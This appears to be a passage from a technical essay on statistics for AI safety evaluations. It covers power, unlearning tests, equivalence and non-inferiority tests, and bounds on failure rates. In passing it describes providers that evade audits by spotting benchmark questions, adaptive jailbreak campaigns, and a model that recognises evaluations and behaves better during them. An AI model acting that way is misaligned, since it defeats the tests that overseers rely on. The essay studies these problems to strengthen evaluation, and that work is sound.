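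For models A and B, the 38% power figure is useful if the evaluator decided beforehand that a rise from 2% to 4% matters. If the evaluator used those rates only because they were the observed ones, the calculation just converts the p-value to another scale.

### What a stricter significance level does to a pass

Researchers have begun to write standards for these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and deciding in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. It also warns against inferring "no effect" from a non-significant result without considering power and precision. If uplift studies followed this advice, readers would not have to reconstruct intervals from t-values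 and footnotes.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines lower the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 because the field is young, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. This makes sense when a company claims that its product doubles productivity, since the stricter level makes that claim harder to establish.

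When a null result counts as reassurance, a stricter significance level makes it easier for a model to pass. A study with 80% power at the 0.05 level has about 50% power at 0.005 if its size and the true effect stay the same. In the laboratory trial, the power to detect a doubling of the odds would fall from 36% to about 10%, and the power to detect a tripling would fall from 73% to about 38%. In the comparison of models A and B, a model that really fails twice as often would pass 87% of the time instead of 62%.

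Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would also turn some warnings into passes. Among participants in the laboratory trial who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI help succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This was one of several secondary results, so some caution is justified. An evaluator using the 0.05 level would treat it as a warning, but one who passes everything above 0.005 would record it as "no significant difference".

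*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains advice that would prevent much of this. It recommends choosing the sample size using the stricter significance level, which takes about 70% more participants for the same power. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 300 people per group instead of 175. The paper also recommends treating p-values as a continuous scale of evidence, using labels such as "suggestive" rather than "significant" and "non-significant", and considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

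A team that followed all of this would be unlikely to mistake a weak study for a reassuring one. But people may adopt the 0.005 threshold, which is easy to apply, without collecting the larger sample. The guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and very large pre-registered studies, but not for trials whose null result would be used to declare a model safe.

For those trials, the consequences that OpenAI describes are a reason to use a higher significance level, not a lower one. If the evaluator of models A and B used 0.20 instead of 0.05, the chance of detecting the doubled failure rate with 400 prompts would rise from 38% to 65%, but one in five comparisons between identical models would raise a false alarm. That may be acceptable if the evaluator can follow up an alarm with more prompts, but less so if each follow-up is another eight-week trial. Even at 0.20, the developer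 still passes by default when the data are poor. Only a test that reverses the burden of proof, such as a non-inferiority test, would change that.

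## Failing a model because a significant difference was found

With enough data, an evaluator who fails every model that differs significantly from its reference will also fail some that have nothing wrong with them.

### Retrained models that fail the test

Ribero and colleagues, whose tests rejected properly retrained models, used a small image classifier that had to forget ten randomly chosen photographs. Because training is random, they produced 5,000 models with each procedure. They split each set of 5,000 into ten groups of 500 to run every test ten times. Each test compared unlearned models with models retrained without the ten photographs.

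They tested for an exact match, then allowed a tolerance, ε. If P_U and P_R are the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, the null hypothesis is that

P_U(S) ≤ e^ε × P_R(S) for every set of outcomes S,

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0 the distributions must be identical. With ε = 0.1, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other.

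| Procedure | Share of tests failed, ε = 0 | Share of tests failed, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining images | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning the neurons most active on the forgotten images | 100% | 10% |
| Dampening the weights most important for them (SSD) | 100% | 10% |
| Training on random labels for them, then fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining from scratch with half as many passes | 100% | 100% |
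| Retraining from scratch with larger batches | 100% | 40% |

With no tolerance, every procedure failed every time. Ribero and colleagues also tried three other kernel tests, and two of them gave the same verdicts. The third, KALE, rejected each procedure in at most half of its tests, which they attribute to its poor performance on this kind of data. A developer who wanted to pass could have chosen KALE.

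The tolerance did not fix the problem. Retraining with half as many passes still failed every test, while pruning and SSD, which only approximate retraining, passed nine times out of ten. An evaluator who trusted these verdicts would prefer pruning to retraining from scratch. With ten repetitions, these shares are rough. An observed share of 40%, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

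A larger ε would help less than one might expect, because the condition applies to every outcome, however rare. Suppose a measurement of the models follows a normal curve, and changing the batch size shifts its average by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Values more than about two standard deviations above the average then become over 10.5% more likely, which violates the condition. The violation amounts to only about 0.04% of models, but a large enough test would detect it. Formal definitions of unlearning often add a second tolerance, δ, to allow such small violations.

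The underlying mistake is to define successful unlearning as matching one particular retrained model. Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better null hypothesis might be that the unlearned model matches some model that legitimate retraining could have produced, whatever the batch size or number of steps, but nobody yet has a practical test of that hypothesis.

### Closer to the retrained model or to the original

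Their own remedy adds the original model, which did see the forget set. The null hypothesis of this three-sample test is that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the average features of two distributions. With U, R and O for the unlearned, retrained and original models, the p-value is

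p = Φ(−[MMD²(U, R) − MMD²(U, O)] / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard error of the difference in brackets. A low p-value is evidence that unlearning left the model closer to the original.

Both kinds of retraining passed all of these tests, as they should. Fine-tuning, pruning and SSD failed all of them, and random labelling passed.

Some geometry shows why the test works and what it misses. MMD² is a squared straight-line distance, so picture the original and retrained models as two points a distance d apart. The unlearned model has moved a fraction a of the way from the original towards the retrained model, and has also drifted a distance b sideways. Then

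MMD²(U, R) − MMD²(U, O) = [(1 − a)²d² + b²] − [a²d² + b²] = (1 − 2a)d².

The sideways drift b cancels, so it doesn't affect the result. That is fine for a different batch size, which probably moves a model mostly sideways. But the damage from a destructive unlearning method can also be mostly sideways, and the test doesn't detect that either. A model passes if it has moved more than halfway towards the retrained one, even if it is ruined, or has moved only 51% of the way and kept nearly half of the original difference. Random labelling passed, but that doesn't show how close it came to retraining.

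The test also counts unlearning as successful unless the data show otherwise, so a developer with few models to compare is more likely to pass.

### Why an exact match may be impossible

There is a more basic objection to testing for an exact match. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. They showed that when a model learns in stages, as language models do, such a method cannot match the retrained model for every order of the stages. Their proof is for linear regression with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. It runs as follows:

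1. Train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Each stage fits its own data while staying near the previous weights, so the two models end up with different weights. Call the difference Δ₀.
2. Run gradient ascent on the same forget set from both models. After t steps the difference is Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where I is the identity matrix and M = (2η/k)XᵀX. Here X contains the k forget examples and η is the step size. The answers that the models should forget are the same for both, so they cancel.
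3. The part of Δ₀ that affects predictions on the forget examples grows at every step, and the rest stays fixed. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially. If the gap grows by 10% per step, it is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50.
4. The retrained model is a single target. Two models cannot both be within a distance r of it if they are more than 2r apart, so eventually at least one of them misses.

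Gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so exponential growth overstates the problem for a developer who stops early. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran short unlearning experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and changed only the position of the refusal data. Then they made the models unlearn the refusals.

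The order of the training data affected how easily refusals were unlearned. After one pass of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusal data came first and by 2.9 if they came last. Refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, which is too consistent to be due to random seeds. These experiments compare unlearned models with one another, so they don't show how far any of them was from a retrained model.

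Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the order of training, using only the forget set, and matching retraining. The result does not cover methods that also train on retained data, such as TOFU's gradient difference. For gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, it is a further reason to expect, before running any test, that an exact-match null hypothesis is false. The test then mainly shows whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference.

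### False alarms across a large suite

Even when the null hypothesis is true, a model can fail because the evaluator ran many tests. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one in 40 categories of harm, at the 0.05 level, and the models are identical. On average two categories will show a significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

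so a rule that fails the new model for any significant category would fail a perfect copy 87% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0004 and 0.00127, Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis and Holm rejects both.

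Either correction makes real problems harder to find. If the failure rate in one category doubles from 2% to 4%, the chance of detecting the increase with 400 prompts per model falls from 38% to about 6% at the Bonferroni cut-off. The evaluator could instead retest each significant category on fresh prompts and fail the model only if the difference appears again. That would detect the doubling about 15% of the time, with roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm somewhere in the suite. Neither figure is good, and the better remedy is to use more prompts per category.

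In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 66 times, at the 0.05 level, whether a service's outputs matched the official ones, and rejected a match 40 times. Faithful services would have produced about three rejections, so false alarms cannot explain the overall result. Individual verdicts are less certain. Gemini-2.5-pro failed one of its six tests, but at least one failure in six independent tests would occur about 26% of the time even if all three services were faithful. A separate fingerprinting method identified the model as Gemini-2.5-pro at all three services.

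### Significant for one model but not for another

Evaluators who run many tests can also be misled by comparing which results are significant, because one result can be significant and another not even when there is little evidence that the two differ. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 16 of 400 prompts. One safety patch reduces this to 6 in a fresh sample of 400, and another to 8. The first improvement is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.10). A direct comparison of 6 failures with 8 gives a p-value of about 0.6, which is hardly any evidence that one patch is better, so it would be a mistake to report that the first works and the second doesn't.

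Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). They argue that even large gaps between p-values can be noise, which goes further than the familiar complaint that 0.049 and 0.051 fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary line. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would call "nothing" and "very strong evidence". The estimates behind them are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53. If they come from two independent experiments of the same size, the standard error of that difference is √2, or about 1.41. The difference is then only 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.28.

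The same caution applies to the shadow API audit, in which GPT-5-mini failed the test at one service and passed at another on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. To show that the two services differ, an auditor would have to compare their outputs with each other.

### When a yes-or-no test fits the question

A test of exact equality is better suited to checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. This check also matters for safety research, because many evaluators reach models through other companies' services. Under one jailbreak attack, Zhang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 for Gemini-2.5-flash on the official service and about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. A safety evaluation run through those shadow APIs would have understated the risk.

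*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this purpose. The auditor collects about ten completions per prompt from the service and the same number from the model's published weights. The test counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same character. If completions from the same source match each other more closely than completions from different sources, the two distributions differ. In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money). It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024.

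The null hypothesis suits this question because a provider can make it true by running the published weights, whereas most unlearning methods can't match retraining exactly. Even a small undisclosed change matters to customers, because they paid for a particular model. The main risk is falsely accusing a provider, and the significance level limits the probability of that.

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that outputs can vary with hardware, batch size and inference software even when every visible setting is fixed. Gao and colleagues accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights, and rejected an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. They used a significance level of 0.01, divided by three when they combined results from three sets of prompts.

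*API-TAIL* (2026) extends this idea to 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. Its test scores how surprising each response is under the advertised model, then adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, as a change of settings would. It counts the responses that still look out of place and compares the count with the highest cut-off that any legitimate configuration requires. This is close to the null hypothesis that Ribero and colleagues wanted for unlearning. It is feasible here because an auditor with the weights can generate text under each configuration, which takes far less compute than retraining a model in every legitimate way.

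The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated for the same configurations, had no power against 10% substitution in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests. But when the auditor used the provider's default settings and allowed long responses, the new test never detected 10% substitution by one copy of an earlier release of the advertised model, even with 400 requests. With fixed settings and short responses, it detected the same substitute 71% of the time.

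A pass is weak evidence that a provider is honest. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gao and colleagues' test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest cases, close to the intended 5%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also describes providers that try to evade audits by detecting benchmark questions and answering those honestly, or by mixing in a cheaper model at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

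### Why the p-value still does not measure the change

A low p-value can justify concluding that a provider changed the model, but it does not show how large the change was. The p-value also depends on the number of completions, just as forget quality depends on the number of questions. It can also reach a floor. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues calculated p-values from 1,000 simulated comparisons, which cannot distinguish values much below 0.001, so a watermark and a complete replacement of the model could both produce a p-value at that floor.

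The choice of prompts matters just as much. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied. At temperature zero, the model gives each about half the time. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. With five such prompts and three samples of each, their method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning, ranking a changed model above an unchanged one 87% of the time.

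The average across all the changes they tested was 90%, compared with 61% for a version of Gao and colleagues' test at a similar cost. The models had changed by the same amount, but the evidence was much stronger with the tied prompts. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. In one, the provider's changelog confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a different 14-billion-parameter one, but a much smaller change could have triggered the same alarm.

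Gao and colleagues estimated the size of each difference separately, using the MMD and about 100 completions per prompt. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as Llama-3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Even this distance was only a moderate guide to performance, explaining about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints on coding problems (R² = 0.392).

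An auditor can also require a change to be both large and clearly more than noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. It reported a change only if the measured difference exceeded a fixed size and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running average. This left 37 suspected changes from more than 1.7 million responses.

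## Tests and bounds that require evidence of safety

An evaluator can prevent a model from passing just because the test was weak by reversing the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is then that the new model is worse than the old one by an unacceptable amount, and the model passes only if the data reject it. The smallest unacceptable difference is the equivalence margin, which the evaluator must choose before seeing any results.

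### What the reversal changes

Suppose the old model fails on 10% of prompts, and an increase of 5 percentage points or more would be unacceptable. The table gives the approximate chance that a new model passes under each rule, with both tests at the 0.05 level.

| New model's true failure rate | Rule for passing | 100 prompts per model | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (unacceptable) | No significant difference | 81% | 43% | 0.2% |
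| 15% (unacceptable) | Data reject an increase of 5 points or more | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% (no change) | No significant difference | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% (no change) | Data reject an increase of 5 points or more | 32% | 76% | over 99.9% |

Under the reversed rule, cutting the test from 400 prompts to 100 leaves a bad model's chance of passing at 5% but makes a good model much less likely to pass, so the developer has a reason to pay for more prompts. Even with 400 prompts, however, about one in four harmless models fail for lack of data.

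The reversed rule is also less likely to fail models over differences too small to matter. With 2,000 prompts, a new model that is truly 2 points worse would pass about 92% of the time, compared with 48% under the usual rule.

### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators met this problem decades ago, when they had to judge whether a generic drug delivers about as much of its active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original does. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined a better method while working at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Statisticians call it TOST, for two one-sided tests. Applied to failure rates, it has four steps:

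1. Choose a margin M, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model's failure rate is lower than the old one's by M or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is higher by M or more.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests reject, usually at the 0.05 level.

If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

(d + M) / SE and (M − d) / SE,

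and each must be at least 1.645, the point on the normal curve with 5% of the area above it. Both tests have to succeed, so it is enough to report the larger of the two p-values, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains in a guide for psychologists.

Suppose the old model fails on 9% of prompts and the new one on 11%. The observed difference is 2 points, and the margin is 5 points.

| | 400 prompts per model | 2,000 prompts per model |
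|---|---|---|
| Failures, old and new | 36 and 44 | 180 and 220 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.1 points | 0.95 points |
| 90% confidence interval | −1.5 to 5.5 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| p-value for "no difference" | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| p-value for "lower by 5 points or more" | 0.0005 | below 0.0001 |
| p-value for "higher by 5 points or more" | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

With 400 prompts, the data show neither a significant difference nor equivalence. An evaluator who passes models when the difference is not significant would pass the new model, even though its failure rate could plausibly be more than 5 points higher. With 2,000 prompts, the data show both a significant difference and equivalence, because the new model is probably worse, but almost certainly by less than 5 points.

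Requiring the 90% interval to lie within the margins is equivalent to TOST. The condition (M − d)/SE ≥ 1.645 can be rearranged as d + 1.645 × SE ≤ M, which means the top of the 90% interval is no higher than M. The other test requires the bottom to be no lower than −M. The false-pass rate is at most 5% rather than 10%, because the true difference cannot be both 5 points too high and 5 points too low, so only one end of the interval can cause a false pass.

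The equivalence test also needs a minimum number of prompts. With failure rates near 10% and a margin of 5 points, fewer than about 195 prompts per model give a 90% interval too wide to fit inside the margin, so the test could not show equivalence even if both models had the same number of failures.

### When only one direction matters

A non-inferiority test drops one half of TOST and keeps only the hypothesis that the new model is worse than the old one by the margin or more, because there is no need to guard against a new model that gives far fewer harmful answers. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the same reason for drug trials, where a new treatment that turns out better than the old one would not be equivalent but would certainly be acceptable. Unlearning usually calls for the two-sided test, because a model can miss its reference by forgetting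 too little or by overcorrecting.

In the worked example, the new model fails the non-inferiority test with 400 prompts, because the interval reaches 5.5 points, but passes with 2,000. Drug regulators usually use the stricter 95% interval, which limits false passes to 2.5%. That interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points with 400 prompts and from 0.1 to 3.9 with 2,000, so the model still fails with 400 and passes with 2,000.

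With 2,000 prompts, the new model counts as "non-inferior" even though it is significantly worse, so the term can mislead. FDA illustrates this kind of result and warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely shows that two drugs are similar. An evaluator should say that the failure rate may have risen by as much as 3.9 points, not that the new model is as safe as the old one.

Small increases can also add up. If a developer compares each release with the one before, five releases in a row could each be 2 points worse and still pass a test with a 5-point margin, and together they would raise a failure rate from 10% to 20%. Comparing every release with the same fixed model would prevent this.

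The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an evaluator needs about 450 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test at the 0.05 level if both models truly fail 10% of the time. The number rises to about 1,200 if the true rates are 9% and 11%. With a margin of 1 point and a true rate of 10% for both models, it is about 11,000.

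### Why good power is not enough

Adding a power calculation to the usual test can make an evaluation fail because it is precise. Under this "power approach", a model passes if the difference is not significant and the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed the flaw in drug trials, where developers had used the approach for years.

In one of his examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the two drugs count as equivalent. If a more precise trial finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference becomes significant and the drugs no longer count as equivalent. Yet the more precise trial gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20. TOST correctly finds equivalence only in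 that trial.

The power approach also has an unpredictable error rate. It could wrongly declare equivalence up to 6% of the time in a trial with about 12 participants and up to 9.6% of the time in a larger one, and this maximum approaches 20% as trials grow. An evaluator who has chosen the margin for the power calculation already has everything needed to run TOST instead.

### Careless tests can still pass a model

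Requiring evidence of safety protects against small samples, but not against an evaluation that can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. More data from such an evaluation will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and the new one to 20%, but the automatic judge catches only one harmful answer in five. The measured rates are then 2% and 4%. With 2,000 prompts per model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points, so the new model easily passes a test with a 5-point margin, even though its true failure rate is 10 points higher than the old model's.

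Medical regulators call the ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity, and American and European guidance treat doubts about it as a central weakness of non-inferiority trials. Careless work in an ordinary trial tends to hide a drug's benefit, which hurts the developer, but FDA warns that "sloppiness" in a non-inferiority trial pushes the result towards a pass. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft released for public comment, says doubts about assay sensitivity can make such a comparison impossible to interpret.

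Where ethics allow, medical trials address this problem by adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected an inferior drug either. An AI evaluator can avoid the ethical difficulty by using a model known to be dangerous, such as a version without safeguards, as the third group and running the same test on it. Kaur calls this a positive control and writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

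### Two unlearning papers that used TOST

Equivalence tests have begun to appear in unlearning research. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026), Habbati, Merlo and colleagues examined SalUn, a popular method for making image classifiers forget. SalUn changes only the weights it estimates to be most important for the data being removed. The researchers first replaced these weights with a random selection of the same size, then let all the weights change. They wanted to show that SalUn's selection makes no practical difference, and a non-significant result would not have been enough to show that.

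The main measure was an attack that averages a model's internal features for five images of the forgotten class, then tries to recognise other images of that class by how close their features are to that average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time after SalUn, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with no restriction. It succeeded only 41.5% of the time against a model retrained without the class. Each comparison used ten observations, one per class, each averaged over three training seeds. Every pair of methods was equivalent within a margin of 5 points chosen in advance (p < 0.001).

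The same attack gave much noisier results on CIFAR-100, which has finer categories. Over the ten classes tested, the three methods differed by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but the TOST p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Habbati and colleagues correctly read these results as showing neither equivalence nor a difference, and estimated that they would need about 40 classes to settle the question. (The formula in Lakens gives nearly 60 if the differences between methods vary as much as the 13 points they quote.) The dataset has 100 classes, so they could have collected the data with more computing time. Instead they relied on a steadier measure, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features, which showed equivalence on both datasets. In the introduction, they say that the methods are equivalent on both datasets, without distinguishing between the two measures.

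They give two reasons for the 5-point margin. Results vary by 3 to 4 points between training seeds, and a difference of less than 5 points would not matter to an attacker. Seed noise makes a small difference hard to measure, but it doesn't justify ignoring one. The second reason would justify that, and it is plausible here because an attack that works 93% of the time is hardly less worrying at 88%.

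A month earlier, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) used TOST to study copyright in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned small Llama models on translated Dutch literature, then used unlearning to remove some of the works. Another language model scored how closely the output resembled the source texts, from 0 to 1. They set the margin at 0.1, about half a category on the scoring scale, and described the procedure correctly in their methods. But in the caption of their results table, they wrote that equivalence "is rejected" when the TOST p-value is above 0.05.

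That repeats the original mistake with the hypotheses swapped. A TOST p-value above 0.05 means that the test failed to reject a difference as large as the margin, not that such a difference exists. For the English model, similarity in world-building fell from 0.98 before unlearning to 0.89 after, and the table gives the difference as 0.08, which is inside the margin of 0.1. The TOST p-value was 0.30, so the test showed neither that the two models are equivalent nor that they differ by more than the margin. Schuirmann warned in 1987 that further studies of the same two products might establish equivalence after one study had failed to.

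Showing that a difference exceeds the margin requires a test in the opposite direction. When the same standard error applies, the p-value of that test is 1 minus the TOST p-value, so it is below 0.05 only when the TOST p-value is above 0.95. Only 3 of the table's 18 comparisons meet that condition, and all three measure literal copying. The other 15 are undetermined.

Scharrenberg and Sun also say the tests compare the unlearned models with the models before any fine-tuning, but the table compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, on works that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. Other results in the paper better support their broader conclusion that unlearning did not return the models to their original state. On those same works, average stylistic similarity was 0.23 to 0.30 before fine-tuning and still about 0.83 to 0.86 after unlearning.

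### An upper bound for a single model

Sometimes an evaluator has no earlier model to compare with, or too few prompts for a useful comparison. They can still put an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If a model truly fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent prompts without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 prompts can reject, at the 0.05 level, any failure rate of 1% or more. After n prompts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n.

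When a test finds failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. One failure in 300 prompts gives a bound of 1.6%, and three give 2.6%. For models A and B in the running example, with 16 and 8 failures in 400, the bounds are 6.0% and 3.6%. As with non-inferiority tests, a developer gains nothing by testing less, since 30 prompts without a failure only show that the rate is below about 10%.

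A strict limit on a small sample will also reject some good models. If the developer must show a rate below 1% with 300 prompts, a single failure is enough to reject the model, and a model with a true rate of 0.25% would pass only 47% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, a model could fail up to four times and still pass, and the same model would pass 89% of the time.

AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, illustrates why bounding one model's failure rate takes much less data than comparing two models. A model with a failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures on the benchmark, and would produce none only 0.5% of the time. Zero failures is therefore strong evidence that the rate is below 1%, and Kaur gives the 95% upper bound as 0.57%. But a second model with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three failures. The expected gap between the two models is 2.6 failures, while chance alone moves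 that gap by about 2.8, so no analysis of the two counts could reliably tell the models apart.

Even a bound requires many prompts when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates that showing a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 prompts without a failure, and showing it is below 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as many. For some catastrophic harms, an acceptable rate may be lower still, and the developer would need other kinds of evidence.

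### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population the claim covers. Related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones, as they do in a comparison of two models. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the bound after 300 prompts without a failure rises from about 1% to 1.9%.

Untested types of prompt are a more serious problem, because no number of clean results on other prompts can rule out failures on them. A model might fail only on a type of request that is rare in the benchmark but common in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't show that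 the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. But without an argument linking the test prompts to real use, a bound of 1% applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Even when a model's failure rate is low, an attacker who tries many random prompts has a good chance of success. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, someone who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Determined attackers don't choose prompts at random, and those who learn from each refusal or share methods that work should do better.

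Evaluators can test against adaptive attackers by employing people or models who adapt their attacks, but they have to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the previous answers. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%. Bringing the bound down to 5% would take 59 independent campaigns, all of them failures.

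An adaptive testing campaign can provide much more evidence than a single benchmark prompt if it separates safe models from dangerous ones, even though bounds of this kind make such testing look weak. Kaur gives an example in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. To judge how reassuring a failed campaign is, the evaluator therefore needs to know how often it succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

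All of these calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that recognises an evaluation and behaves better during it could complete any number of tests without a failure.

### Who sets the margin

Schuirmann left the choice of margin to experts in medicine and drug delivery, not to statisticians. Choosing a margin for an AI model likewise requires judging how much extra harm is acceptable. If users send a model a million dangerous requests a month, a margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 50,000 additional harmful answers, and a margin of 0.1 points allows up to 1,000. Whether either number is tolerable depends on how much harm the answers could do. A 5-point margin might be reasonable for rude language but far too large for instructions for making a pathogen.

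The harm each possible error would do also determines how strong the evidence should be, which is a separate decision from the margin. Kaur derives a rule for a test that produces no failures. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and considers failure rates of 1% (unsafe) and 0.5% (acceptable) equally likely before the test. The regulator should approve the model only if a result with no failures is at least 100 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the unsafe one, which takes 915 prompts. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about 9,200. This standard is demanding because even an acceptable model would almost never get through that many prompts without a failure. In practice the regulator would have to allow some failures and use a larger sample.

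Medical regulators have worked with margins for decades, and some of their reasoning applies to AI safety evaluations. FDA describes how it judged reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Giving patients a placebo would have been unethical, so the trial compared reteplase with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. Medical experts decided that a new drug must keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. It did, and FDA approved reteplase.

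The same method would work badly for AI safeguards. If safeguards reduce a model's failure rate from 40% to 10%, a requirement to keep half of that benefit would allow the rate to rise to 25%. The European Medicines Agency makes this objection to margins based only on a share of an earlier drug's effect, because losing a large part of a large effect may be unacceptable.

The FDA's document covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes using these trials to evaluate safety. The European draft covers safety too, and says that the margin should represent an acceptable increase in risk. It says the margin should be fixed before the trial, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence a later choice. It also rejects a wider margin for a drug based on advantages that its developer only assumes it has. AI developers will be tempted to argue similarly that a more useful model should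 be allowed more failures. That may be a good argument for releasing a model, but it belongs in the final decision, where people can weigh measured harms against measured benefits.

### The objection that margins are arbitrary

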